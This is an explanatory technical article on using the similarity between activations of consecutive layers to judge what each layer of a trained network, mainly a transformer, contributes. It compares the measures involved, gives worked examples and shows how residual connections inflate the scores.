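# Correlation between the activations of consecutive layers as a diagnostic of information flow in trained neural networks

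## Layers, activations and what the diagnostic is meant to show

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of steps called layers. Researchers who want to know what the layers of a trained network do often start with a measurement that takes little compute. They run some inputs through the network, record the numbers that come out of each layer, and calculate how closely these match the numbers from the layer before. Any such measure is called consecutive-layer correlation. Many researchers plot the values against depth and use the curve to judge how much each layer contributes. They take a low value to mean that the layer transforms its input heavily, and a high value to mean that a smaller network could do without the layer.

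### Layers, units and training

A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A layer's activation vector is the list of its units' activations for that input. Just as two numbers define an arrow on a sheet of paper, 4,096 activations define an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so comparing two layers means comparing arrows.

In the simplest networks, each unit multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. One common function turns negative totals into zero. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over a very large number of examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. For a language model, the desired output is the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

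After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations vary with the input. A correlation score for a pair of layers therefore depends on both the network and the texts or images the researcher chose.

### The transformer and its residual stream

Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. Transformers usually have from 12 to more than 100 layers, and the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 126 (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*).

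A transformer first converts each token into a vector. Each layer (often called a block) then updates these vectors in two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it calculates a weight for that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the token's vector. Barolo's example is the word "bank", which starts with the same vector in every sentence but ends up with a different one depending on whether "river" or "money" came before it. The second step, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), processes each token separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original size.

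Both steps add their result to the existing vector and do not replace it. If $x_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell(x_\ell)$ is everything the layer adds, then

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell).$$

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to a running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream; other papers call its value at a given depth the hidden state. At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus all the updates so far. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing and in which information persists unless a later layer deletes it.

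The vector entering layer 20 is the starting vector plus 19 updates, and the vector leaving it is the same sum with one more term. The architecture therefore makes the activations of consecutive layers somewhat similar whatever the network has learned, which affects how the diagnostic should be read. Older networks without these additive connections compute each layer's activations afresh, so they don't have this built-in similarity.

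*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for values that have just passed through a nonlinear function, and uses "unit" for coordinates elsewhere, including those of the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with all the weights that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior. The architecture therefore gives no individual unit of the stream a meaning of its own, and a correlation calculated unit by unit depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

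The last component is layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. It subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. Many current models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. Early transformers normalised the stream after each addition (post-norm). Modern ones mostly normalise only the copy that goes into the attention or MLP step (pre-norm), which lets the stream itself grow. Normalisation removes the vector's size, so a pre-norm layer's computation depends almost entirely on the direction of its input. This is a fair reason to compare layers by direction, as most of the measures do.

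### Correlation in a small example

Suppose a unit's activations at layer 5 on four input texts are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the same unit's activations at layer 6 are 2, 3, 5 and 6, the texts keep their order and roughly their spacing, and the correlation is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. If the layer 6 values are instead in the order 5, 2, 6 and 3, the correlation falls to −0.14, and the unit's activation at layer 5 is almost no help in predicting its activation at layer 6.

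If layer 5 gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 and layer 6 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1 even though every activation has doubled, because correlation depends on the pattern of the activations and not on their scale. Cosine similarity, the other common measure, is also unaffected by scale. It is the cosine of the angle between two layers' whole activation vectors on one input, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

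Comparisons of this sort are older than language models. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys studies in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning in which researchers present the same stimuli to two systems, such as two brains or a brain and a network, and measure how far their internal representations agree. The layer diagnostic applies this idea within one network, with two neighbouring layers as the two systems.

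### Two comparisons that share a name

"Correlation across layers" can refer to two different measurements, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Consecutive-layer correlation measures how much the vector for a given input changes from one layer to the next. In *Transformer Dynamics*, for example, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 units. They recorded the stream twice in each layer, before the attention step and before the MLP step, which gave 64 vectors per text. For each unit, they calculated the correlation between successive recordings over 1,000 samples, always at the last token. They also calculated the cosine similarity between successive whole vectors.

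The other measurement follows the correlation between the activations that two inputs produce at the same layer as depth increases. For networks with random weights, *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) gives a rule that predicts this correlation at one layer from its value at the layer before. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) used this rule in *Deep Information Propagation* to work out how deep a signal can travel. In what they call the ordered phase, any two inputs grow more alike with depth until their activations become indistinguishable, whereas in the chaotic phase even nearly identical inputs become less alike. A variant compares the tokens of a single text with one another. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) uses it to explain why one placement of the normalisation step makes token vectors converge.

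The consecutive-layer cosine can indicate a large change when the cosine between inputs indicates none. Suppose a layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so that input A goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and input B from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8). Each input's new vector is perpendicular to its old one, so the consecutive-layer cosine is 0, but the cosine between A and B stays at 0.8.

The consecutive-layer curve can also stay high and flat while a network separates its inputs completely. For example, if the activation vectors for two inputs start almost together and rotate three degrees per layer in opposite directions, the cosine between consecutive layers stays above 0.998 for each input, but after thirty layers the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions.

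### From similarity to dispensability

The diagnostic is popular because of a three-step inference: a high correlation means that the layer changed its input little, a layer that changes its input little contributes little to the network's computation, and the network can do without a layer that contributes little.

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that high similarity between a layer's input and output indicates minimal change, which suggests that the layer contributes little to the model's function and motivates deleting it. Other papers apply similar reasoning with numerical cut-offs. *FoldGPT* (2024) takes cosine similarities above 0.9 as a sign that most intermediate layers play a minimal role in transmitting information. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies a run of late layers with similarities above 95% as "idle".

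Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, give the most careful argument for why the chain might hold. The final state of the stream is a sum with one term per layer. Each layer's update depends on the stream that earlier updates built, so losing a term can matter more than it would if the terms were numerous and independent. If layer 20 is deleted, layer 21 receives the vector that used to enter layer 20. Gromov and colleagues note that such a mismatch should generally be very damaging. But if layer 20 barely changed the stream, layer 21 receives almost the same input as before, and its update should be almost the same. They extend the argument to a run of layers, whose input should resemble its output if the run is to be removable. They also expect deletions near the start to do more harm than deletions near the end, since an early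 error passes through more layers.

The argument is plausible, but its links are only approximate, and each can fail. The doubling example shows how the first can fail, since a perfect correlation can hide a large change in scale. The second assumes that larger changes matter more, but later layers may amplify a small change into a large one. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) call this a snowball effect in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. Kim and Lim (2026) raise a related concern in *Functional Depth Is Learned*. They point out that tools which inspect layers singly or in pairs can measure the result of each layer but miss any computation that several layers perform only together. The third link can fail because a layer that does little on average may still be indispensable for a few inputs. The converse fails too, since a network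 may still work without a layer that does a lot if another layer can do the same job. Later sections test each link.

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work, use the diagnostic to get a quick overview of where processing happens. Pruning researchers, who shrink trained networks by deleting parts of them, use it to choose which layers to delete. *FoldGPT* also uses it to find similar layers that can share one set of weights. The diagnostic is appealing largely because it takes little compute. A single pass over some sample texts yields a score for every layer, while directly testing a 32-layer model means deleting each layer in turn and running the evaluation 32 times.

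The third group, designers of new architectures, tend to see high similarity as a fault to correct. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) plots the cosine similarity between the inputs to successive layers for two versions of OLMo-1B, one with ordinary pre-norm connections and one with connections of learnable strength. The concern is "representation collapse", in which deep layers become so alike that extra depth adds little.

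### Four meanings of "sensitive"

Testing whether the diagnostic identifies the important layers requires a separate measure of importance. Papers often use the terms "sensitivity" and "importance" to describe layers, but these terms have at least four different meanings.

Removal sensitivity is how much a network's performance drops when someone deletes a layer and feeds its input straight to the next one. Hinostroza and colleagues measure the drop as the share of above-chance accuracy lost. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-way multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%, and answers 58% correctly without a certain layer. It has lost 22 of its 55 points above chance, so the layer scores 0.4. A negative score means the model does better without the layer. Other researchers use perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text. The choice of measure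 matters because a layer may be vital for arithmetic but irrelevant to general prose. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) distinguishes its own measure, which describes the stream as it accumulates over the whole model, from layer removal, which is local and specific to a task.

Compression sensitivity is the effect of keeping a layer in place but storing its weights less precisely. The usual method is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 32 or 16. Rounding a layer's weights should usually do less damage than deleting the layer. But the order of layers by sensitivity to rounding may differ from their order by sensitivity to deletion, and in principle the rounding error could be larger than a weak layer's entire update.

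To measure input sensitivity, a researcher alters the text or image slightly, keeps the network unchanged, and measures how far a given layer's activations move. When the alteration is very small, this amounts to measuring the gradient, or slope, of the activations with respect to the input. Input sensitivity is closely tied to the correlation between two inputs, since an input and its altered copy are two inputs that start out very close together.

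Activations at some point in the network are causally responsible for a particular output if they determine it. The standard test is activation patching. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model answers "Italy" to one prompt and "France" to another. The researcher copies the output of one MLP step from the "France" run into the "Italy" run, and the answer changes to "France". The inserted activations are ones the model produces in normal use, whereas deleting a layer can give later layers inputs they never otherwise receive. A drop in accuracy after deletion may then reflect those unusual inputs as much as the loss of anything the layer computed.

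The result of patching also depends on what the researcher copies. Replacing the entire residual stream at layer 20 may well flip the answer even if layer 20 itself added nothing, because the stream carries everything that the first 19 layers contributed.

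## How the similarity of two layers is computed

Every measure in this section compares two tables of activations, one for each layer, with a row per input and a column per unit. The score can depend on which inputs and token positions the researcher chooses, and on where in the layer they record the activations. The formulas also differ in what counts as a change. For example, a rotation of all the activations is a complete change under some formulas and no change under others.

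### Inputs and token positions

Pruning papers usually feed the network ordinary text. Gromov and colleagues averaged over 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages, because it resembles the data that language models learn from. They add that someone pruning a model for a particular task could measure similarity on that task's data instead. Men and colleagues used PG19, a collection of books.

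Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, show how much the inputs can matter. They studied six pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained further in reasoning. In each pair, they used the similarities between layers to find the run of layers whose place in the overall pattern had shifted most. They first used 87 problems from a mathematics benchmark as inputs. When they used problems from the 2024 AIME competition instead, the run overlapped the original one in only two of the six pairs, and with the 2025 problems it overlapped in none.

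The next choice is which tokens to compare, since a 500-token text yields 500 vectors per layer. Gromov and colleagues use only the last token, because in models that read from left to right it is the only one whose vector depends on the whole text. Men and colleagues average over every token of every text. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also covers every position from which the model predicts a next token, across 4,800 documents. A third option is to average the token vectors of each text and then compare the averages. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, runs its tests on language models both with a single token and with the average.

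The cosine similarity between two layers' mean vectors can differ from the average cosine similarity between each token's vectors in the two layers. Suppose a text has two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a layer swaps the vectors. Each token's new vector is perpendicular to its old one, so the average cosine is 0. But the mean vector is (0.5, 0.5) both before and after, so the cosine between the means is 1.

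The first token needs particular care because in many language models it attracts a large share of the attention regardless of its content. Researchers call such a token a sink token. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that, past a certain depth, the sink token's vectors at any two layers have a cosine close to 1, while for all other tokens the cosine falls as the layers get further apart. If a ten-token prompt has a sink token with a cosine of 1 and nine other tokens with a cosine of 0.90, the average is 0.91, and in a long text the sink token barely changes the average. But a researcher who measured only the first position would conclude that the layers do almost nothing. And if every text begins with the same start marker, a left-to-right model gives that position the same vector at a given layer for every text, so there is no variation to correlate.

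The first position is a reasonable choice in models such as RoBERTa, where every token can draw on the whole text and a classifier bases its prediction on a marker token at the start. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) compares layers using only that token. For models that take both text and images, *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) calculates separate scores for text tokens and image tokens, because a combined score could obscure what happens to one kind.

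### Where in the layer to record

Most studies of language models record the residual stream at the boundary between layers. Fernando and Guitchounts also recorded it halfway through each layer, which separates the effect of the attention step from that of the MLP step. Lee and colleagues recorded activations at 11 points within the attention and MLP computations of each layer.

Activations recorded inside a residual block contain only what that block is computing, not the accumulated stream. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compared all the layers of a 62-layer residual image network and found a grid pattern, which they attribute to the architecture. Activations recorded after an addition resembled each other, but those recorded inside the blocks did not resemble them. A curve that mixes the two kinds of recording will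 therefore zigzag for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

In pre-norm models, a researcher can record either the residual stream or the normalised copy that a layer takes as input. The two can give different angles between layers because the normalisation's learned rescaling multiplies each unit by its own factor.

### Two layers as two tables

Let $X$ be the table of activations for one layer and $Y$ the table for the next, each with $n$ rows for the same $n$ inputs in the same order. Row $x_i$ is the activation vector for input $i$, and each column lists one unit's activations across all inputs. Each input is a text, or a single token if the researcher keeps every token. For most measures, the researcher first centres the columns by subtracting each unit's average, so that only its variation across inputs counts. Cosine similarity is normally computed without centring.

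The running example is a layer with two units whose activations on four inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The activation matrix has one column per unit, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and both columns already average zero. The next layer could rotate the activations by 90 degrees, giving (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Or it could multiply the first unit's activations by ten, giving (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

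### Pearson correlation, unit by unit

Pearson correlation compares a column of $X$ with the same column of $Y$. For unit $u$, with averages $\bar X_u$ and $\bar Y_u$,

$$r_u=\frac{\sum_i (X_{iu}-\bar X_u)(Y_{iu}-\bar Y_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (X_{iu}-\bar X_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (Y_{iu}-\bar Y_u)^2}}.$$

The correlation between a unit's activations in two layers ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the later activations are an exact increasing linear function of the earlier ones, and 0 means no linear relation. Each pair of layers yields one value per unit, so Fernando and Guitchounts look at the distribution of the values as well as their average.

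In the rotated example, the first unit's activations change from (1, −1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, −1, 1). The products sum to zero, so $r_1=0$, and the second unit's correlation is also 0. In the stretched example, both correlations are 1 because shifting a unit's activations or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change the Pearson correlation.

Correlating each unit with the unit at the same index in the next layer makes sense in a residual stream, because each layer adds a number to the unit's previous value. Without additive connections, units at the same index in different layers don't correspond to each other. Shuffling one layer's units along with their weights would change the per-unit correlations but not the network's outputs.

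One remedy is to find the best partner for each unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), describes how Li and colleagues (2015) paired units by correlation and then averaged over the pairs. But a strict one-to-one pairing still fails on the rotated example. The rotation also flips a sign, so pairing each unit with the other one gives correlations of 1 and −1, which average to 0.

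### Cosine similarity and angular distance, input by input

Cosine similarity compares rows. For input $i$,

$$\cos(x_i,y_i)=\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|},$$

where $\|x_i\|$ is the vector's length. The result lies between −1 (opposite directions) and 1 (same direction), and researchers average it over inputs or tokens. Men and colleagues subtract that average from 1 and call the result Block Influence, so a layer that leaves all directions unchanged scores 0.

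Rotating the example by 90 degrees gives a cosine of 0 for all four inputs. The stretch gives a cosine of 1 for all four because each input lies on an axis. An input at (1, 1) would move to (10, 1), with a cosine of 0.77. Changing a vector's length does not affect cosine similarity, but changing the scale of one unit generally does.

Unlike Pearson correlation, cosine similarity doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes in a residual stream, because applying the same rotation to both layers' activations leaves every cosine unchanged.

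Cosine similarity is sensitive to anything that all the inputs share. Suppose we add a constant offset of (10, 10) to both layers in the rotated example. The first input's activations are then (11, 10) in the first layer and (10, 11) in the second, and their cosine is 0.995 instead of 0. The other three cosines are all above 0.99. Pearson correlation removes the offset and still gives 0 for both units.

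Angular distance is the angle itself, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$d(x_i,y_i)=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(\cos(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

*Group-SAE* (2024) explains that an angular distance of 0 means the same direction, 0.5 means perpendicular and 1 means opposite. Gromov and colleagues use this measure for pruning but don't expect the choice between it and cosine similarity to matter much. The two measures always agree on which layer turns a single vector more, but their averages over many tokens can disagree. If one layer leaves the direction of half the tokens' vectors unchanged and turns the other half by 60 degrees, the average angle is 30 degrees and the average cosine is 0.75. If another layer turns every vector by 40 degrees, the averages are 40 degrees and 0.77. The first layer therefore changes the vectors less than the second when measured by average angle, but more when measured by average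 cosine.

### Canonical correlation, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) lets the units mix before comparing them. It looks for a weighted combination of the units in one layer and a weighted combination of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for a second pair of combinations, uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\operatorname{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i).$$

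The score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is usually the mean of the $\rho_i$, or of their squares, over as many pairs as the narrower layer has units. In the rotated example, the old layer's first unit equals the new layer's second unit, and the old layer's second unit equals the negative of the new layer's first, so both canonical correlations are 1. They are also 1 after the stretch. Applying an invertible linear map to a layer does not change the CCA score. Such a map is any mixing and rescaling of units that another mixing could undo.

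Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore that much. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that it should, because a linear layer placed directly afterwards could reverse any such map without changing what the network does. In the stretched example, the next layer would only have to divide its weights on the first unit by ten. Kornblith and colleagues accept this for a finished network but reply that scale matters during training, because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which the activations vary most. They also found that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, which suggests that scale carries information.

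They also object that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and its activations have full rank, any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score whatever the activations are. A few thousand units are enough to fit a few hundred inputs perfectly. Fernando and Guitchounts's 1,000 samples are plenty for Pearson correlation, but with 4,096 units per layer, CCA on the same data would generally return 1 for any two layers, even unrelated ones.

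Two variants try to stop weak directions from counting as much as strong ones. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first finds the directions in which each layer varies most and keeps just enough of them to explain a set share of the variance, usually 99%. It then runs CCA on what remains. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) keeps everything but gives more weight to the combinations that account for more of the original activations:

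$$\rho_{PW}=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,X_j\rangle|,$$

where $h_i=Xw_i$ is the $i$-th combination and $X_j$ is the $j$-th column. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the result.

A third change to the running example makes the variants give different scores. It keeps the stretched layer's large first unit and replaces the small second unit with the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, which are uncorrelated with both old units. One canonical correlation is then 1 and the other is 0, so the CCA mean is 0.5. PWCCA gives 0.91 because it weights the large unit ten times as heavily. SVCCA gives 1 because the first unit accounts for just over 99% of the old layer's variance, so SVCCA drops the second before comparing the layers.

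### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't match units at all. For each layer, it builds a table of how similar every input is to every other input, and then it compares the two tables. Linear CKA uses the dot product as its measure of similarity between inputs, so the tables are $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The score is the cosine between them, treated as two long lists of numbers. With centred columns, this equals

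$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the inputs have the same arrangement relative to one another, up to overall size.

In the running example, each input's dot product with itself is 1, its dot product with its opposite is −1, and all the others are 0. Rotation changes none of these, so CKA is 1. After the stretch, the entries for the first two inputs become 100 and −100, while the last two inputs' entries remain 1 and −1. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding the products gives 404. The square roots of the tables' sums of squared entries are 2.83 and 200.01, and 404 divided by their product is 0.71. Larger stretches hardly lower the score, since it can't fall below $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.707, in this example.

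Kornblith and colleagues show that the main difference from CCA is the weighting. Let $u_i$ be the patterns across inputs along which the first layer varies (its principal components, scaled to length 1) and $\lambda_i$ their variances, with $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ for the second layer. The mean squared canonical correlation adds up the squared overlaps $\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$ with equal weight. Linear CKA multiplies each overlap by the two variances:

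$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

A direction along which the activations vary little can therefore change completely with almost no effect on the score. In the third version of the example, where a new second unit replaces the old one, CKA is above 0.999. Yet the third and fourth inputs both have activations (0, −1), so no later layer can separate them.

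Some papers report both CKA and cosine similarity because they measure different things. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, uses CKA for the overall structure of a layer and cosine similarity for the directions of individual samples. The two often agree in practice. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) compared each layer of a vision transformer, trained on two image datasets, with the last layer and found that the average cosine similarity closely follows CKA, even though cosine similarity doesn't use relations between inputs. Such agreement is plausible in a residual network, where layers don't usually rotate the whole stream, but the rotated example shows that the formulas don't guarantee it.

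CKA scores are also hard to compare across papers. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA in five code packages. The versions differ in how they measure similarity between inputs, how they estimate the alignment from a limited sample, and whether they report the score or its angle. They can give very different values on the same two datasets, and no simple rescaling converts one into another.

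### The best linear map

The last measure asks how well a linear function of one layer can predict the next. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, centre both tables, divide each by its overall size to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and define

$$\text{linearity score}=1-\min_A\|\tilde XA-\tilde Y\|_F^2.$$

Here $A$ can be any matrix. The score is $R^2$, the share of the later layer's variance that the best linear prediction explains, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The rotation and the stretch both score 1 because each is a linear map. Replacing the small second unit gives a score of 0.98.

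This score is the only one here that directly tests whether a layer does something a linear map could not. But a score of 1 doesn't mean that the layer preserved its input. If the next layer kept only the first of the two original units, a linear map would predict its output perfectly, even though half of the variance would be gone. Predicting the earlier layer from the later one would give 0.5. The limit on the number of inputs applies here too, because a linear map can usually fit anything when there are as many units as inputs.

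Razzhigaev and colleagues found scores close to 1 for all the language models they tested. The score was considerably lower when they calculated it for the layers' updates alone. The two scores measure different things, since the first includes everything the residual stream carried over from the previous layer.

The table gives each measure's result for the three changes to the example, and the changes the measure ignores in general. "Rotation" here means rotating one layer independently of the other, and includes reflecting or reordering its units.

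| Measure | Rotate by 90° | First unit × 10 | Small unit replaced | Changes ignored | Equal widths needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, per unit | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | Shift or positive rescaling of any unit | Yes |
| Cosine, mean over inputs | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | Positive rescaling of any input's vector | Yes |
| Angular distance, mean | 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 | As for cosine | Yes |
| CCA, mean | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Any invertible linear map; shifts | No |
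| SVCCA (99%) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | No |
| PWCCA | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | Uniform scaling, shifts | No |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 | Above 0.999 | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | No |
| Best linear map | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | Any invertible linear map of the earlier layer; rotation and uniform scaling of the later one; shifts | No |

### From Hotelling to the layer-matching test

Most of these measures are older than deep learning. Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation in 1936 to relate two sets of variables. Linear CKA is equivalent to a coefficient that Ledyard Tucker published in 1951 for comparing factor analyses. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace the idea of comparing relations among inputs, instead of the inputs themselves, to Shepard and Chipman's 1970 work in psychology. Neuroscientists later used this approach to compare brain areas and species. Raghu and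 colleagues brought canonical correlation to deep networks with SVCCA in 2017, and Morcos and colleagues followed with PWCCA in 2018.

There were several competing measures and no agreed way to choose among them when Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test. In two trained networks with the same design but different random starting weights, layer 4 of one should resemble layer 4 of the other more than it resembles any other layer. They trained ten small image networks of ten layers each and counted how often each measure gave the matching layer the highest similarity score. They left out the output layer, so guessing would succeed about one time in nine.

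| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean of squares | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean of squares | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The gap between measures was much smaller for transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models with 12 sublayers each, using 75,804 tokens, and every measure did far better than chance. The ranking depended on where they recorded the activations. Just after the attention or MLP computation, CCA with squared correlations found the right sublayer 95.3% of the time and linear CKA 86.0%. After the result was added to the residual stream, linear CKA fell to 73.6% and linear regression to 36.9%, while CCA stayed at 95.2%. Linear CKA's advantage on image networks therefore doesn't extend to every network.

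The test also differs from the layer diagnostic because it compares separately trained networks, whose units are unrelated, so a measure can pass only if it ignores at least the order of the units. There is no reason to expect per-unit correlation and cosine similarity to pass, but they may still be good choices for neighbouring points in one residual stream, where the units do correspond. *ReSi* includes a test closer to the diagnostic, which checks whether a measure gives lower similarity to layers that are further apart in the same network. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer as residual connections do, could break this expectation, so Klabunde and colleagues adjust the test to allow for them.

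Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA within single networks, in an early version of the diagnostic. They made an image network deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.8% with doubling, then fell to 93.7% with four repeats and 91.3% with eight. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one, as measured by CKA. To check whether those layers were doing anything useful, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which agreed with the CKA result.

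## How much correlation residual connections produce by themselves

Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so its input and output resemble each other even when the layer has computed something new. How closely they match depends on the update's size and direction.

### One layer

Let $x$ be the stream that enters a layer and $f$ the update, so that $x+f$ leaves it. Let $k$ be the length of $f$ divided by the length of $x$, and let $p$ be the cosine between the two. The dot product of $x$ and $x+f$ is $\|x\|^2(1+pk)$, and the squared length of $x+f$ is $\|x\|^2(1+k^2+2pk)$. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output:

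$$r=\frac{1+pk}{\sqrt{1+k^2+2pk}}.$$

The same formula gives the Pearson correlation for a single unit if $k$ is the standard deviation of the update across inputs divided by that of the state, and $p$ is the correlation between the update and the state.

If the update is perpendicular to the stream, $p$ is 0 and $r=1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$. The similarity is then 0.71 for an update as long as the stream, 0.89 for an update half as long, and 0.96 for an update 30% as long. A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an update about 14% as long as the stream.

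When updates are small, cosine similarity mostly measures their relative size, and their direction makes little difference. For $k$ below 1, the lowest possible similarity is $\sqrt{1-k^2}$, at $p=-k$. With $k=0.3$, for example, the similarity is at least 0.95 whatever the update's direction.

The direction of a layer's update can still be informative. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) treats a cosine near zero between the update and the residual stream as a sign that the layer writes a new feature, a negative cosine as erasure, and a positive one as amplification. But it compares the update with the resulting state, which already contains the update, so a perpendicular update half as long as the incoming stream would have a cosine of 0.45 instead of 0.

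### A stack of layers

Now suppose that the stream starts at zero and that every layer adds an update of the same size, unrelated to all the others. After $\ell$ layers, the variance of each unit is $\ell$ times that of one update. The states after layers $\ell$ and $m$, with $\ell$ the earlier, have the first $\ell$ updates in common, so their covariance is also $\ell$ times the variance of one update. The Pearson correlation is

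$$\frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\ell}\sqrt{m}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{m}}.$$

For linear CKA, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of one update, the same for every layer. The two states have covariance matrices $\ell\Sigma$ and $m\Sigma$, and the covariance between them is $\ell\Sigma$. Putting these into the CKA formula gives

$$\frac{\|\ell\Sigma\|_F^2}{\|\ell\Sigma\|_F\,\|m\Sigma\|_F}=\frac{\ell}{m}.$$

This is the square of the Pearson correlation, so CKA gives lower values than Pearson correlation for the same network.

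| States compared | Pearson correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| After layers 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| After layers 4 and 5 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| After layers 10 and 11 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| After layers 31 and 32 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| After layers 63 and 64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Every layer in this construction contributes equally, yet the correlation between consecutive layers rises towards 1. Someone reading the curve in the usual way would conclude that the late layers do almost nothing. Adding a starting vector raises the early correlations too. If its variance is four times that of one update, the input and output of the first layer correlate at 0.89.

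### Effective depth

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein use this construction as a yardstick in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. They calculate the linear CKA between every pair of layers and combine the results into one number:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L}{1+2\sum_{s=1}^{L-1}\left(1-\frac{s}{L}\right)\bar c(s)}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\bar c(s)$ is the average CKA between layers that are $s$ apart. Statisticians use the same expression to estimate how many independent observations a correlated series is equivalent to. The effective depth is $L$ if the layers have nothing in common and 1 if they are all identical. Gahtan and colleagues borrow only the weighting and don't claim that a network contains that many independent layers.

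There are $L-s$ pairs of layers at distance $s$, so the weight $1-s/L$ cancels the $L-s$ in the denominator of their average CKA. Effective depth is therefore 1 divided by the mean CKA over the $L \times L$ grid of layer pairs, including each layer paired with itself.

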